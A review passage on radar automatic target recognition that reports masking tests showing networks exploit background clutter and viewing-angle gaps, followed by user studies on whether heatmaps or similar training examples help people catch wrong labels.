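Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 2 with the clutter alone, 3 with the vehicle alone and 1 with the shadow alone. It is 8 with clutter and vehicle, 3 with clutter and shadow, 5 with vehicle and shadow, and 10 with everything. Of the 10 points, the formula assigns 3.5 to the clutter, 5 to the vehicle and 1.5 to the shadow. Clutter and vehicle together score 8, three more than the sum of their separate scores, and the formula splits those three extra points between them.

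Li and colleagues applied the method to eight networks trained on MSTAR. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of the networks it was larger than the vehicle's. ConvNeXt-Tiny relied most on the clutter and also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%.

Li and colleagues also found that contrast is part of the reason. A vehicle's brightness relative to its surroundings differs from type to type but is about the same in the training and test images of any one type, so a network can narrow down the type from contrast alone. When the researchers rescaled the clutter so that every vehicle was, at random, roughly 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground, the clutter's share fell. The larger networks still used the clutter, apparently because they had learned its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

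### Training on the background alone

The most complete test so far is Shaya's, published in November 2026. It covers MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, the newer and larger collection from China's National University of Defense Technology. ATRNet-STAR shows 40 types of civilian vehicle at a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, in five kinds of scene and at four downward radar angles. The vehicles are not always centred in the chip. Liu and colleagues intended ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, partly because of MSTAR's backgrounds.

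The method is simple. The software places a square over the vehicle, the same size for every chip, and produces four versions of the data:

- the full chip;
- the background only, with the square blacked out;
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square blacked out;
- the position of the square only, with no radar image at all.

Shaya trained separate networks on each version, three times with different random starting points, and tested them on images masked the same way. All the networks used one modern design, ConvNeXt-Small, and had first been trained on ordinary photographs.

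| Test accuracy (%) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Position only | – | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the MSTAR background test, the square measured 96 pixels a side, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge of the chip, at least 48 pixels from the vehicle's centre. The network named the vehicle type correctly from this frame in 73.3% of cases. A smaller square of 64 pixels raised this only to 74.9%, so the useful information is not concentrated next to the vehicle. Stray echoes from the vehicle are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

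On ATRNet-STAR, a network shown only the background scored 63.3%, about 25 times the rate for guessing. Part of that score may come from the benchmark's official split, which assigns chips to training and test at random. Shaya warns that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. With such chips in both sets, the network could recognise the exact spot where a vehicle stood. That would still be a shortcut, and it would raise the full-chip score too.

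These figures measure how well a network can identify targets from the background alone. A network given the full chip could in principle ignore the background, and the vehicle-only scores of 98.5% and 87.3% show that it would lose little accuracy by doing so. Testing whether networks do ignore the background requires changing it and checking whether their predictions change.

### What happens in a new scene

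ATRNet-STAR has an official test for this. Networks are trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Shaya's full-chip network scored 96.8% on unseen chips from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. The vehicle-only network scored 30.8% on the new scenes and beat the full-chip network in all three. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, barely above the accuracy possible from the position of the square alone.

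The eight-point gain is good evidence that the full-chip network had relied on the background, since hiding it would otherwise have made little difference or done harm. That reliance does not explain most of the collapse, because the vehicle-only network also lost 64 points between the old scenes and the new ones. Some of that loss may still come from the ground. The square measured 80 by 80 pixels and the median box around a vehicle only 45 by 45, so about two thirds of a typical "vehicle-only" image was ground or shadow. A tighter mask might have raised the score further, but Shaya reports only this size for ATRNet-STAR.

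For a reviewer, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. The background helps the software label new images that resemble the training collection, but causes wrong labels on those that don't. Neither a test on familiar scenes nor a vendor's accuracy figure from such a test would reveal this problem.

Shaya recounts that Geng and colleagues changed the background without any masking, by pasting different clutter behind MSTAR vehicles in the test images, and that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. This method avoids showing the network an unnatural black area, though a pasted vehicle can have unnatural edges.

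### A network trained on radar

Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network trained on radar images. One might expect such a network to rely more on vehicles than one trained on photographs. SARATR-X is a foundation model, which others can adapt to particular tasks. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images.

SARATR-X matched ConvNeXt on full chips but scored higher on the background, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes it scored 16.8% on full chips and 26.1% on vehicles alone, so hiding the background helped here too. Shaya suggests that the network may have learned a lot about terrain texture from filling in hidden parts, but has not tested the idea.

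Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The experiment shows only that SARATR-X can extract more from a background when it has nothing else to use. The scene change supports Shaya's conclusion only weakly. Hiding the background improved SARATR-X by 9.3 points, only slightly more than ConvNeXt's 8.0, and which network does better in new scenes depends on how they were trained. SARATR-X does better in the official benchmark. The results do show that pretraining on radar does not by itself stop a network from relying on the background.

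### What a mask can give away

Klotz and colleagues' black rectangle raised a model's score for farmland, which showed that a mask can itself change the answer. Shaya limits this problem by masking the training images with black squares in the same way as the test images. Scores on vehicles alone were 34% in Belloni and colleagues' test, without retraining, and 98.5% in Shaya's, with retraining. However, Shaya's square also left some ground and shadow around the vehicle.

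After retraining, each score comes from a different network. The scores measure the information in each region more cleanly, but give only indirect evidence about the network a reviewer would use. Blacking out parts of the test images examines that network itself, with some distortion.

The shape of the mask can also reveal what the target is. Belloni and colleagues used masks that followed the target's outline exactly, so masking a tank left a tank-shaped hole. Shaya's squares are all the same size, so they reveal nothing about the vehicle's size or shape. They could still reveal its position in the chip, so one set of networks was given only the square's position. These networks reached 5.2%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Position therefore provides a little information, but far too little to account for the 63.3% from the background.

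Black can look like shadow in a radar image, so Li and colleagues replaced hidden regions with random noise, and Belloni and colleagues suggest filling them with artificial clutter in future. Shaya adjusted each image's contrast using only the visible pixels, so that hiding a bright vehicle would not change how the remaining grass looked.

### Where heatmaps agree with these tests

Heiligers and Huizing's Grad-CAM maps marked clutter for six MSTAR target types, and every masking study since has found usable information in the clutter. Belloni and colleagues also made maps for each type by sliding a black square over all its test chips at once and recording how many the network still got right. For the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2 scout car, hiding part of the vehicle reduced accuracy less than hiding part of the surroundings. The network still recognised the BRDM-2 88% of the time when the whole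 vehicle was blacked out. For most tanks and several other vehicles, the sliding-square maps instead highlighted the turret or another tall part.

The agreement is weaker on the shadow. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, by Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, compared nine heatmap methods on six networks at Sandia National Laboratories. The bright areas lay mostly on the vehicle and much less on the shadow. But many of the methods measure influence by comparing the image with a black one. Because a shadow is already nearly black, these methods give it no influence even if the network relies on it. Heiligers and Huizing's 77.0% accuracy from shadows alone shows how much information such a heatmap could miss.

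The nine methods also gave conflicting results. Bauer and colleagues scored the maps for faithfulness with a test similar to deletion. One method's maps seemed faithful for only two of the six networks, while another's seemed faithful for all six. They conclude that no method is clearly best for radar, and recommend using several methods together with numerical checks.

Their data may also explain why the maps favoured the vehicle. The networks learned from simulated radar images and were tested on real ones. Simulated clutter differs from real clutter, so memorising it would have helped little in the test. One would need to test the same networks on backgrounds alone to be sure, because heatmaps may highlight bright vehicles anyway. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that visually prominent features drive heatmaps whether or not those features are informative, and that many convincing demonstrations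 involve objects that stand out from their surroundings. Heiligers and Huizing's maps show that heatmaps can still reveal a reliance on clutter, but a map centred on the vehicle is weak evidence that a network does not rely on clutter.

A single heatmap also has no baseline for comparison. If the map for one chip is bright on the grass to the left of a tank, it doesn't show whether the same happens on every chip or on one in a hundred, or whether the label would have changed without the grass. A background-only test covers the whole test set, and its result can be compared with the rate for guessing. Researchers can partly overcome the limits of single heatmaps by combining many maps, as Bauer and colleagues did with 400 chips, but the combined result still has the faults of the method that made the maps.

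A background-only score of 73.3% shows that the software could be relying on the ground, but not which nominations it did this for. The test is most useful before anyone buys or deploys the software. Shaya recommends publishing the background-only and vehicle-only scores next to every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs.

### Vehicle types missing from part of the library

The angle from which the radar looks down can also act as a spurious cue, because training images rarely cover every target type at every angle. Shaya first measured how much such gaps reduce accuracy, holding the number of training images constant. Accuracy on ATRNet-STAR averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

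In the next experiment, only some vehicle types lacked training images at the test angle. Thirty of the 40 types had images at two angles, one of them the test angle. The remaining ten had the same number of images, all at the other angle. Shaya rotated the groups so that each type was in the incomplete group once, and compared the results with those of networks trained without any images at the test angle.

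| Gap between the angles | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy for the ten types when the other thirty have them | Share of the ten types' chips labelled as one of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Giving the network more information about other vehicles made it worse at recognising these ten. At the largest gap, it labelled 89.5% of their chips as a type that did have images at the test angle. These mistakes made up 98% of the errors on the ten types, compared with the 77% expected if the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other 39 types. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to associate how vehicles look at an angle with the types it had seen at that angle. The network recognised the thirty better-covered types 68.6% of the time, so an overall score would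 make it look reasonably accurate.

The network's training images included all ten types, but at another angle. The problem is worse for a vehicle missing from the library. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but the figures count labels and do not include confidence scores.

Neither explanation format is likely to expose such an error. The heatmap could be centred on the vehicle, since the vehicle's appearance changes with the angle. The most similar training images would probably show the wrong type at the right angle, which would make them look convincing. Shaya proposes a simple rule that uses the recorded collection angle. For each candidate type, the software calculates the gap between the image's angle and the nearest angle in the library for that type, and refers the image to an analyst if the gap is large. If the analyst sees that the library holds the nominated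 type at this angle, but its main rival only at a very different one, they have a specific reason to doubt the label.

### Camera images and ships

Most of this evidence comes from two radar collections of ground vehicles. Shaya mentions parallel work on ships in Sentinel-1 satellite radar images, in which location and ship size account for much of what the models learn, but has not yet published the figures.

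*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026), the clearest parallel in camera images, examines models that rate building damage after a disaster. Neighbouring buildings usually have similar damage, so a model can do well on average by relying on the neighbours, but it will then fail on buildings whose damage differs from theirs. The paper notes that researchers have often exposed such shortcuts in ordinary photographs by changing only the surroundings, but have rarely done so in damage assessment. In target recognition, the same shortcut would lead a model to label a lorry parked in a row of tanks as a tank.

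It also points out that measured accuracy is too high when test samples lie close to training samples on the ground. MSTAR has a similar weakness, and so might any satellite collection whose training and test images come from the same airfield or harbour. A developer can avoid this by keeping whole sites out of training, as ATRNet-STAR's scene test does with kinds of terrain.

A missing type has also caused errors with camera images. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector that was 89% accurate. Many of its false alarms were ground graders, which are also construction machines and are often painted yellow, but do a different job. When the researchers retrained the software with graders as a separate type, accuracy rose to 95%, and the share of its detections that really were excavators rose from 81% to 91%. They could correct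 the fault because they had looked at the errors and recognised the graders. With military vehicles, the missing type may be one for which nobody has training images.

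## Experiments with heatmaps on ordinary photographs and medical images

The tests described so far measure what the software relies on. Only an experiment with people can show whether they reject more of the wrong labels when they see a heatmap. Most such experiments have used medical scans or photographs of animals and everyday objects, and most participants had no special training.

### Counting benefits and costs

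Of the 68 studies in Müller's 2024 review, 47 compared heatmaps with a condition that had no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 26 of the 47 (55.3%), some null effect in 33 (70.2%) and some cost in 14 (29.8%). These counts add up to 73 because one study can report several outcomes. For example, a study would count in all three categories if heatmaps helped with correct labels, did harm with wrong ones and left response times unchanged.

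The percentages count studies regardless of effect size, so a gain of one point counts as much as a gain of twenty. A study that found a benefit overall but worse performance in one condition counts equally towards both. Müller also set no minimum standard of quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Some of the null effects may therefore come from experiments too small to detect an effect. The tallies show that a benefit is far from certain, but not how likely a heatmap is to help a particular reviewer.

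### Judging the model or the image

These results varied with what people were asked to judge. Heatmaps often helped when the questions were about the model, mostly in cases where the model was wrong. One explanation is that people expect software to succeed on images they find easy themselves, and a heatmap can correct that expectation. Heatmaps helped most clearly in experiments where people had to find a bias in the model.

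When the questions were about the image, heatmaps rarely helped, and mostly only when the model was right. They did not make people better at naming everyday objects or guessing the ages of faces, and they usually did not help doctors classify medical images. The main exception was teaching, where people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar species apart did better in a later test.

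This is discouraging for target recognition, where the reviewer has to judge the image and most needs help when the model is wrong. But Müller acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of question is slight. Müller counted checking whether part of an image matches a given word as judging the image, and accepting or rejecting a model's label as judging the model, although the two tasks have the same structure. Reviewing a nomination looks like the second task, but the reviewer's answer has to be right about the object. We can't tell from Müller's categories which results apply, so the designs of individual experiments matter.

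How useful heatmaps appear also depends on what they are compared with. They look best against random guessing, a weak baseline. Reviewers normally see a confidence score already, and adding a heatmap to such scores has sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and in one experiment done harm. In another experiment that Müller cites, heatmaps made people agree more often with the model's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

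### Predicting a network's mistakes

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict a network's answers for 14 photographs. They predicted whether the network would report a cat in half of the photographs and a horse in the other half. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar training images with the network's answers, some right and some wrong. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these training images, made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

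Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1% (p = .045). Both groups scored below the 71.4% they would have reached by answering "yes" every time, although they could not know that the network had reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 49.2% of the false alarms and 43.8% of the misses, which implies about 45% and 30% for those who did not. Heatmaps therefore helped almost entirely with predicting the network's errors, in line with Müller's pattern. But the study included only four false alarms and four misses, and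 Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each kind of outcome.

The heatmaps also changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, and Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted these into localised features, such as ears and legs, and general ones, such as colour, image quality and background. Localised features made up 83.9% of the answers with heatmaps and 54.6% without. Participants who saw no heatmaps mentioned the background more often. This is a concern because a heatmap that draws a reviewer's attention to the object could make them less likely to suspect that the network depends on the surroundings.

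### Accepting wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the reviewer's task. The researchers showed people a photograph with a heatmap and asked whether the model's prediction was correct. They recruited 50 participants online for each experiment. The photographs showed either birds, whose species most people can't identify, or everyday objects. The researchers hid the predicted label so that participants had to rely on the heatmap instead of their own knowledge.

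The experiments used two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmap shows the actual numbers that produce the label. The last column of the table gives the sensitivity calculated from the average acceptance rates.

| Heatmap and images | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Sensitivity d′ |
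|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

In every case, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by design, so its results show that an accurate account of where the evidence came from was not enough for people to tell good predictions from bad ones.

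The experiment cannot show that the heatmaps caused this leniency, because there was no group without them. Kim and colleagues point out that such a group would have had no basis for an answer, since the label was hidden. Some participants may simply tend to answer "correct" when asked about a machine. A reviewer, unlike the participants, sees the label and can reject "tank" if the object is obviously a lorry.

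In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps for the same photograph, each for a different label, and had to pick the one for the correct label. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, participants succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which label the model had chosen, they succeeded in 69.2% and 53.6% of cases, respectively. So when the model was wrong, participants could often tell which label it had chosen, but the heatmaps gave them almost no help in finding the correct one.

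Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as autonomous driving. A reviewer's preference for heatmaps is therefore poor evidence that heatmaps reduce errors.

### A heatmap that gave away the answer

Ordinary heatmaps may fail because the methods that make them are poor. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this by drawing an artificial, ideal heatmap. Participants compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One worked properly, while the other had learned from mislabelled images and mostly detected cars. After 32 practice images, they judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images.

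The ideal heatmap followed simple rules. If a model reported a bus or train, its heatmap highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If the model reported anything else, its heatmap highlighted some other object. When the two models agreed, the more confident one got the brighter highlight. Anyone who had worked out the rules could always find the correct answer by comparing the two heatmaps.

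Participants scored 67.8% without heatmaps and 75.6% with the ideal ones (p = .249). With only 43 people spread over seven settings, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of this size. The small sample less easily explains why the score with ideal heatmaps was so low. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 85%, even though participants could have read the correct answer off the heatmap every time.

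The score with Grad-CAM was 66.7%, about the same as without a heatmap. SmoothGrad produces finer heatmaps from gradients. People who saw these only during practice scored 80.0%, but those who also saw them during the test scored 48.9%. The second result just missed the significance threshold, which the researchers had made strict to allow for multiple comparisons. Each group had about six people, so both scores may be due to chance.

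The participants' comments suggest how heatmaps might hinder people. Of those who saw heatmaps only during practice, 38.9% mentioned comparing new images with similar earlier ones. Of those who had heatmaps throughout, under 6% did, and most described reading each heatmap instead. In another task, participants had to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Without heatmaps, 83.3% noticed that blurring did not change the answer "no vehicle", compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary heatmaps and 33.3% of those with ideal ones. Im and colleagues think concentrating on individual heatmaps may have made people overlook such simple patterns.

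Ideal heatmaps did help people understand the model. In the task with two models, 41.7% of those with ideal heatmaps described the faulty model's false alarms on cars, compared with 16.7% of those without heatmaps. However, the heatmaps did not significantly improve their decisions about individual images.

### Doctors and healthy eyes

Expert reviewers might do better than online volunteers. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested ten ophthalmologists on 1,796 retinal photographs of people with diabetes. The doctors graded retinal damage on a five-step scale without help, with a model's predicted grades, or with those grades and a heatmap.

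Grades with a heatmap made the doctors more accurate for patients who had the disease (P < .001) but less accurate for those who did not (P = .006), meaning they diagnosed disease in more healthy eyes. This may be because a heatmap usually has a brightest area even when the image shows nothing wrong, and a doctor who looks there for damage may find something that resembles it.

The harm was probably limited to milder diagnoses. The doctors recognised 79.4% of cases of moderate or worse disease without help, 87.5% with the model's grades, and 88.7% with grades and a heatmap. Under the same three conditions, they correctly ruled it out in 96.6%, 96.1% and 95.5% of the other cases, a decline that Sayres and colleagues do not regard as a corresponding loss. Most of the improvement came from the grades, and for most images the heatmap added nothing. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), who summarise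 the same project with slightly different numbers of doctors and images, report that heatmaps did add something when image quality was low, or when the model was uncertain and some disease was present.

These results show that heatmaps can push doctors towards a positive finding. Because the results are split by whether the patient was ill rather than whether the model was right, they don't show how often doctors accepted a wrong grade from the model.

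### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, examined the effects of right and wrong software outputs separately, and those of the heatmap separately from the diagnosis. They collected their data in 2021 from 94 radiographers and radiography students. Each participant judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and answered again. They then saw the software's diagnosis and its confidence. The software was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

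| Accuracy | Before any help | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Software wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the software was right, the gain came from its diagnosis, and the heatmap added nothing. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell slightly after the heatmap, but not significantly. The heatmap did significantly reduce accuracy on X-rays that showed an abnormality (p = .015). Sayres and colleagues had found the opposite, with heatmaps helping on diseased eyes and hurting on healthy ones. Rainey and colleagues gave each person only three examinations, and more than 40% of participants viewed them on a phone. A heatmap shown before the diagnosis may also have a different effect from one shown with it.

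*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports a worse result for heatmaps. Physicians saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each type of explanation, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The most effective format, a box around the suspicious area with a written report, still resulted in 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. With so few cases per format, one difficult image could change the ranking.

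The third experiment raises a problem with all such measurements. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 secondary-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The students worked alone in one session. In the other, they answered first, then saw the software's prediction, its certainty and a Grad-CAM heatmap together, and could change their answer. Help from the software raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = .002), as measured against the labels in the public archive that supplied the X-rays.

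A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same X-rays independently and considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. The software was trained on the archive's labels and could have repeated their mistakes. A student who saw disease that both the labels and the software had missed would be marked as wrongly rejecting good advice. The direction of the remaining overreliance depended on how Baltay and colleagues treated the ambiguous images. The panel members often disagreed before they conferred, so their grades are not certain either.

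A wrong-acceptance rate is therefore only as reliable as the labels used to judge which nominations are wrong. An experiment with overhead imagery would face the same problem if analysts had labelled the images by eye. Using a collection such as MSTAR could avoid this, because the researchers knew which vehicle they were imaging.

These newer studies do not make heatmaps look more promising. They also omit the most useful comparison, in which people see the same labels with and without a heatmap and results are reported separately for right and wrong labels. Baltay and colleagues showed the heatmap and the label together, so they could not measure the effect of the heatmap alone. The newer studies do not necessarily use newer software, either. Baltay and colleagues used ResNet-18, and Rainey and colleagues used its larger relative, ResNet-152.

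### Where the model looked and what it made of it

One explanation for why a heatmap would make a wrong label more convincing is that people take a bright area on the object as a sign that the label is right. The heatmap shows only which parts of the image the model relied on, not how it used them. A highlighted hull seems to support the label "BTR-70", but a model that had mistaken a BTR-60 for a BTR-70 would probably have relied on the hull too.

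Several experiments in Müller's review fit this account. In one, people inferred that the software was correct when the heatmap highlighted informative areas. In another, clear and well-placed heatmaps led people to agree with both right and wrong predictions. Colin and colleagues (2022) found that heatmaps became less helpful as the distinguishing features of two classes became more alike, and did not help people predict which of two similar fox species a model would choose. Shen and Huang (2020) asked people to identify the wrong label that a model had given an image. Heatmaps made people worse at this when the error came from a similar appearance or an associated background, but had no effect when it came from, for example, the model picking out a different object. Look-alikes and misleading backgrounds are two of the main sources of wrong nominations.

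If this account is right and a heatmap on the object reassures people, one in the wrong place should make them warier. Researchers have tested this, and according to Müller, deliberately bad heatmaps have usually changed little. In Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), people estimated ages from photographs of faces with a model's help, and they were about as accurate with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. Two other teams also found that heatmap quality had little effect on performance. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well the heatmap matched the object's position.

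Many participants may have hardly used the heatmaps. Overall accuracy could also have hidden an effect if well-placed heatmaps made people accept both more right labels and more wrong ones, which the experiment with well-placed heatmaps suggests can happen. This effect would not explain the missing correlation in Kim and colleagues' results, because confidence should still have been higher when the heatmap was on the object. However, their participants did not see the labels, so they could not check whether the highlighted part fitted the label.

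A simpler possibility is that any explanation, whatever it contains, makes an answer seem better supported. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment without heatmaps in which seeing the software's prediction made people more accurate. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. The "where, not what" account explains well why a heatmap helps little with look-alikes, but it is less certain that the position of the bright area is what persuades people to accept a wrong label.

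The position of a highlight clearly matters when people have to search. Müller describes an experiment on visual quality control in which people performed worse with misplaced simulated highlights than with none. Studies of airport baggage screening and other search tasks have found similar harm. An analyst scanning a wide satellite scene for vehicles is also searching, so a good highlight could save time and a bad one could cause the analyst to miss a vehicle. But when the software has already cut out a chip with the vehicle in the middle, the reviewer knows where to look.

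## Experiments with similar examples, alone and against heatmaps

Unlike a heatmap, similar examples give the reviewer known vehicles to compare with the one in the chip. This comparison can expose a wrong label only if the reviewer can see how the vehicle's true type differs from the labeled type. In the most informative experiment so far, examples helped people judge everyday objects but made them worse at judging dog breeds.

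### Three nearest images or a heatmap

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 members of the public photographs with a network's label and confidence score, and asked them whether each label was right. Of these, 161 saw photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels for animals and everyday objects, and the other 159 saw photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. The network was ResNet-34, which labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

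Each person was in one of five groups. One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Another also saw the three training images closest to the photograph. The other three groups each saw a different heatmap instead of the training images: Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation or a salient-object map. Extremal perturbation masks parts of the image to find the small area that best preserves the label's score. A salient-object map comes from a separate network that marks the most prominent object in a picture, so it contains no information about the classifier.

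The software took the three nearest images only from the class the network had chosen, so a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" appeared with three lorikeets. Before every question, all five groups also saw a short definition of the label and three typical training images of it. The experiment therefore measured what the nearest examples add to a few typical ones. A reviewer with no reference pictures might gain more from the nearest examples.

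The photographs came from three pools of equal size. The network had labeled the first pool correctly and the second incorrectly. The third contained adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly so that the network would mislabel them. About two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, far more than in normal use.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

With everyday objects, people who saw examples decided correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence score and 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM. With dogs, the corresponding figures were 57.2%, 61.7% and 60.6%. People who saw examples did statistically significantly better than those with Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and statistically significantly worse than those with only the confidence score on dogs.

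The appendix by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen reports results separately for correct and incorrect labels. In the table below, the first two columns of figures, and the sensitivity and threshold calculated from them, are for unaltered photographs. The figures for adversarial images are derived from the published averages.

| Photographs and help | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Adversarial images: wrong labels accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
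|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 29% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
| Objects, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 30% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
| Objects, nearest examples | 89.3% | 36.7% | 25% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 32% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 35% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Dogs, nearest examples | 79.6% | 67.0% | 42% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

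With everyday objects, examples helped people accept right labels and reject wrong ones, so sensitivity rose. With dogs, examples led people to accept more labels, both right and wrong. Their sensitivity fell slightly and their threshold for accepting a label dropped, so the examples mostly made them more lenient. On the adversarial dogs, examples raised acceptance of wrong labels by about ten points.

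In the same dog experiment, examples look successful when the results are weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs in the original collection. The network labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence. People with examples accepted 97.5% of those labels, compared with 86.7% for people with only the confidence score. After weighting, people with examples made the correct decision 82.9% of the time, the best result of any condition. A simple rule of accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.5 was correct 81.1% of the time.

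Yet people with examples accepted more wrong dog labels at every level of network confidence. When the network was confident and wrong, they accepted 81% of its labels, compared with 74% for people who saw only the score. A developer who tested examples on a normal mix of images and reported overall accuracy would see an improvement but miss that people accepted more wrong labels.

### Why the effect changed direction

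Someone who sees a bee-eater next to three lorikeets can notice that it lacks their blue and orange pattern, even if they don't know the name of either bird. But an Eskimo dog that the network has labelled a malamute looks much like the three malamutes beside it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen think this resemblance persuaded people who don't know what separates the breeds to accept the label. Heatmaps did not solve the problem either, since they often highlighted the dog's whole face, which looked reasonable whether the label was right or wrong.

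The two collections differ in how much people know about the subjects and in how alike the classes are. Before each question, the researchers asked people whether they knew the class. With examples, people made correct decisions on 56.4% of the dogs when they said they knew the breed and 57.8% when they said they did not. Someone who knows what a malamute is may still be unable to tell one from an Eskimo dog, so self-reported familiarity is a poor measure of the ability to tell similar breeds apart.

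Visual similarity also caused trouble with the everyday objects. When the network was unsure and wrong, people shown examples rejected 55.0% of its labels, while those shown only the confidence score rejected 59.2%. The difficult cases included palaces and monasteries, and two kinds of corgi. Debatable official labels weaken this evidence, because they were involved in about 63% of the mistakes that people shown examples made at this level of confidence.

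### Numerals that people can and cannot read

Experiments with handwritten digits more clearly separate the effect of people's knowledge from the effect of similar examples. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) had people rate a network's readings of handwritten digits, some with similar digits from the training data and some without. According to Ford and Keane's (2022) summary in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, people who saw examples still recognised the network's errors but rated them as "less incorrect". The examples did not change ratings of correct readings.

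*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. Every participant could presumably read digits, so examples can apparently make an error seem more reasonable even to people who know the subject thoroughly.

Ford and Keane then compared familiar digits with Kannada numerals, an Indian script that their 96 English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. They chose numerals from the two scripts that varied by similar amounts, so that the main difference was people's knowledge. Participants first saw a standard form of each numeral, then rated 42 readings, 18 of them wrong, each shown with three similar training images.

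Participants spotted 77% of the network's wrong readings of familiar digits but only 43% of its wrong readings of Kannada numerals. They recognised correct readings almost every time with familiar digits and 90% of the time with Kannada. Lack of knowledge therefore reduced accuracy much more when the network was wrong. Participants spent about 15 seconds on a wrong reading in either script, so they did not make up for their lack of knowledge by looking longer.

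People also rated the examples as fairly helpful for the Kannada errors (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for familiar digits), although they missed most of those errors. Participants in Kim and colleagues' heatmap experiments likewise valued explanations that often failed to help them catch errors.

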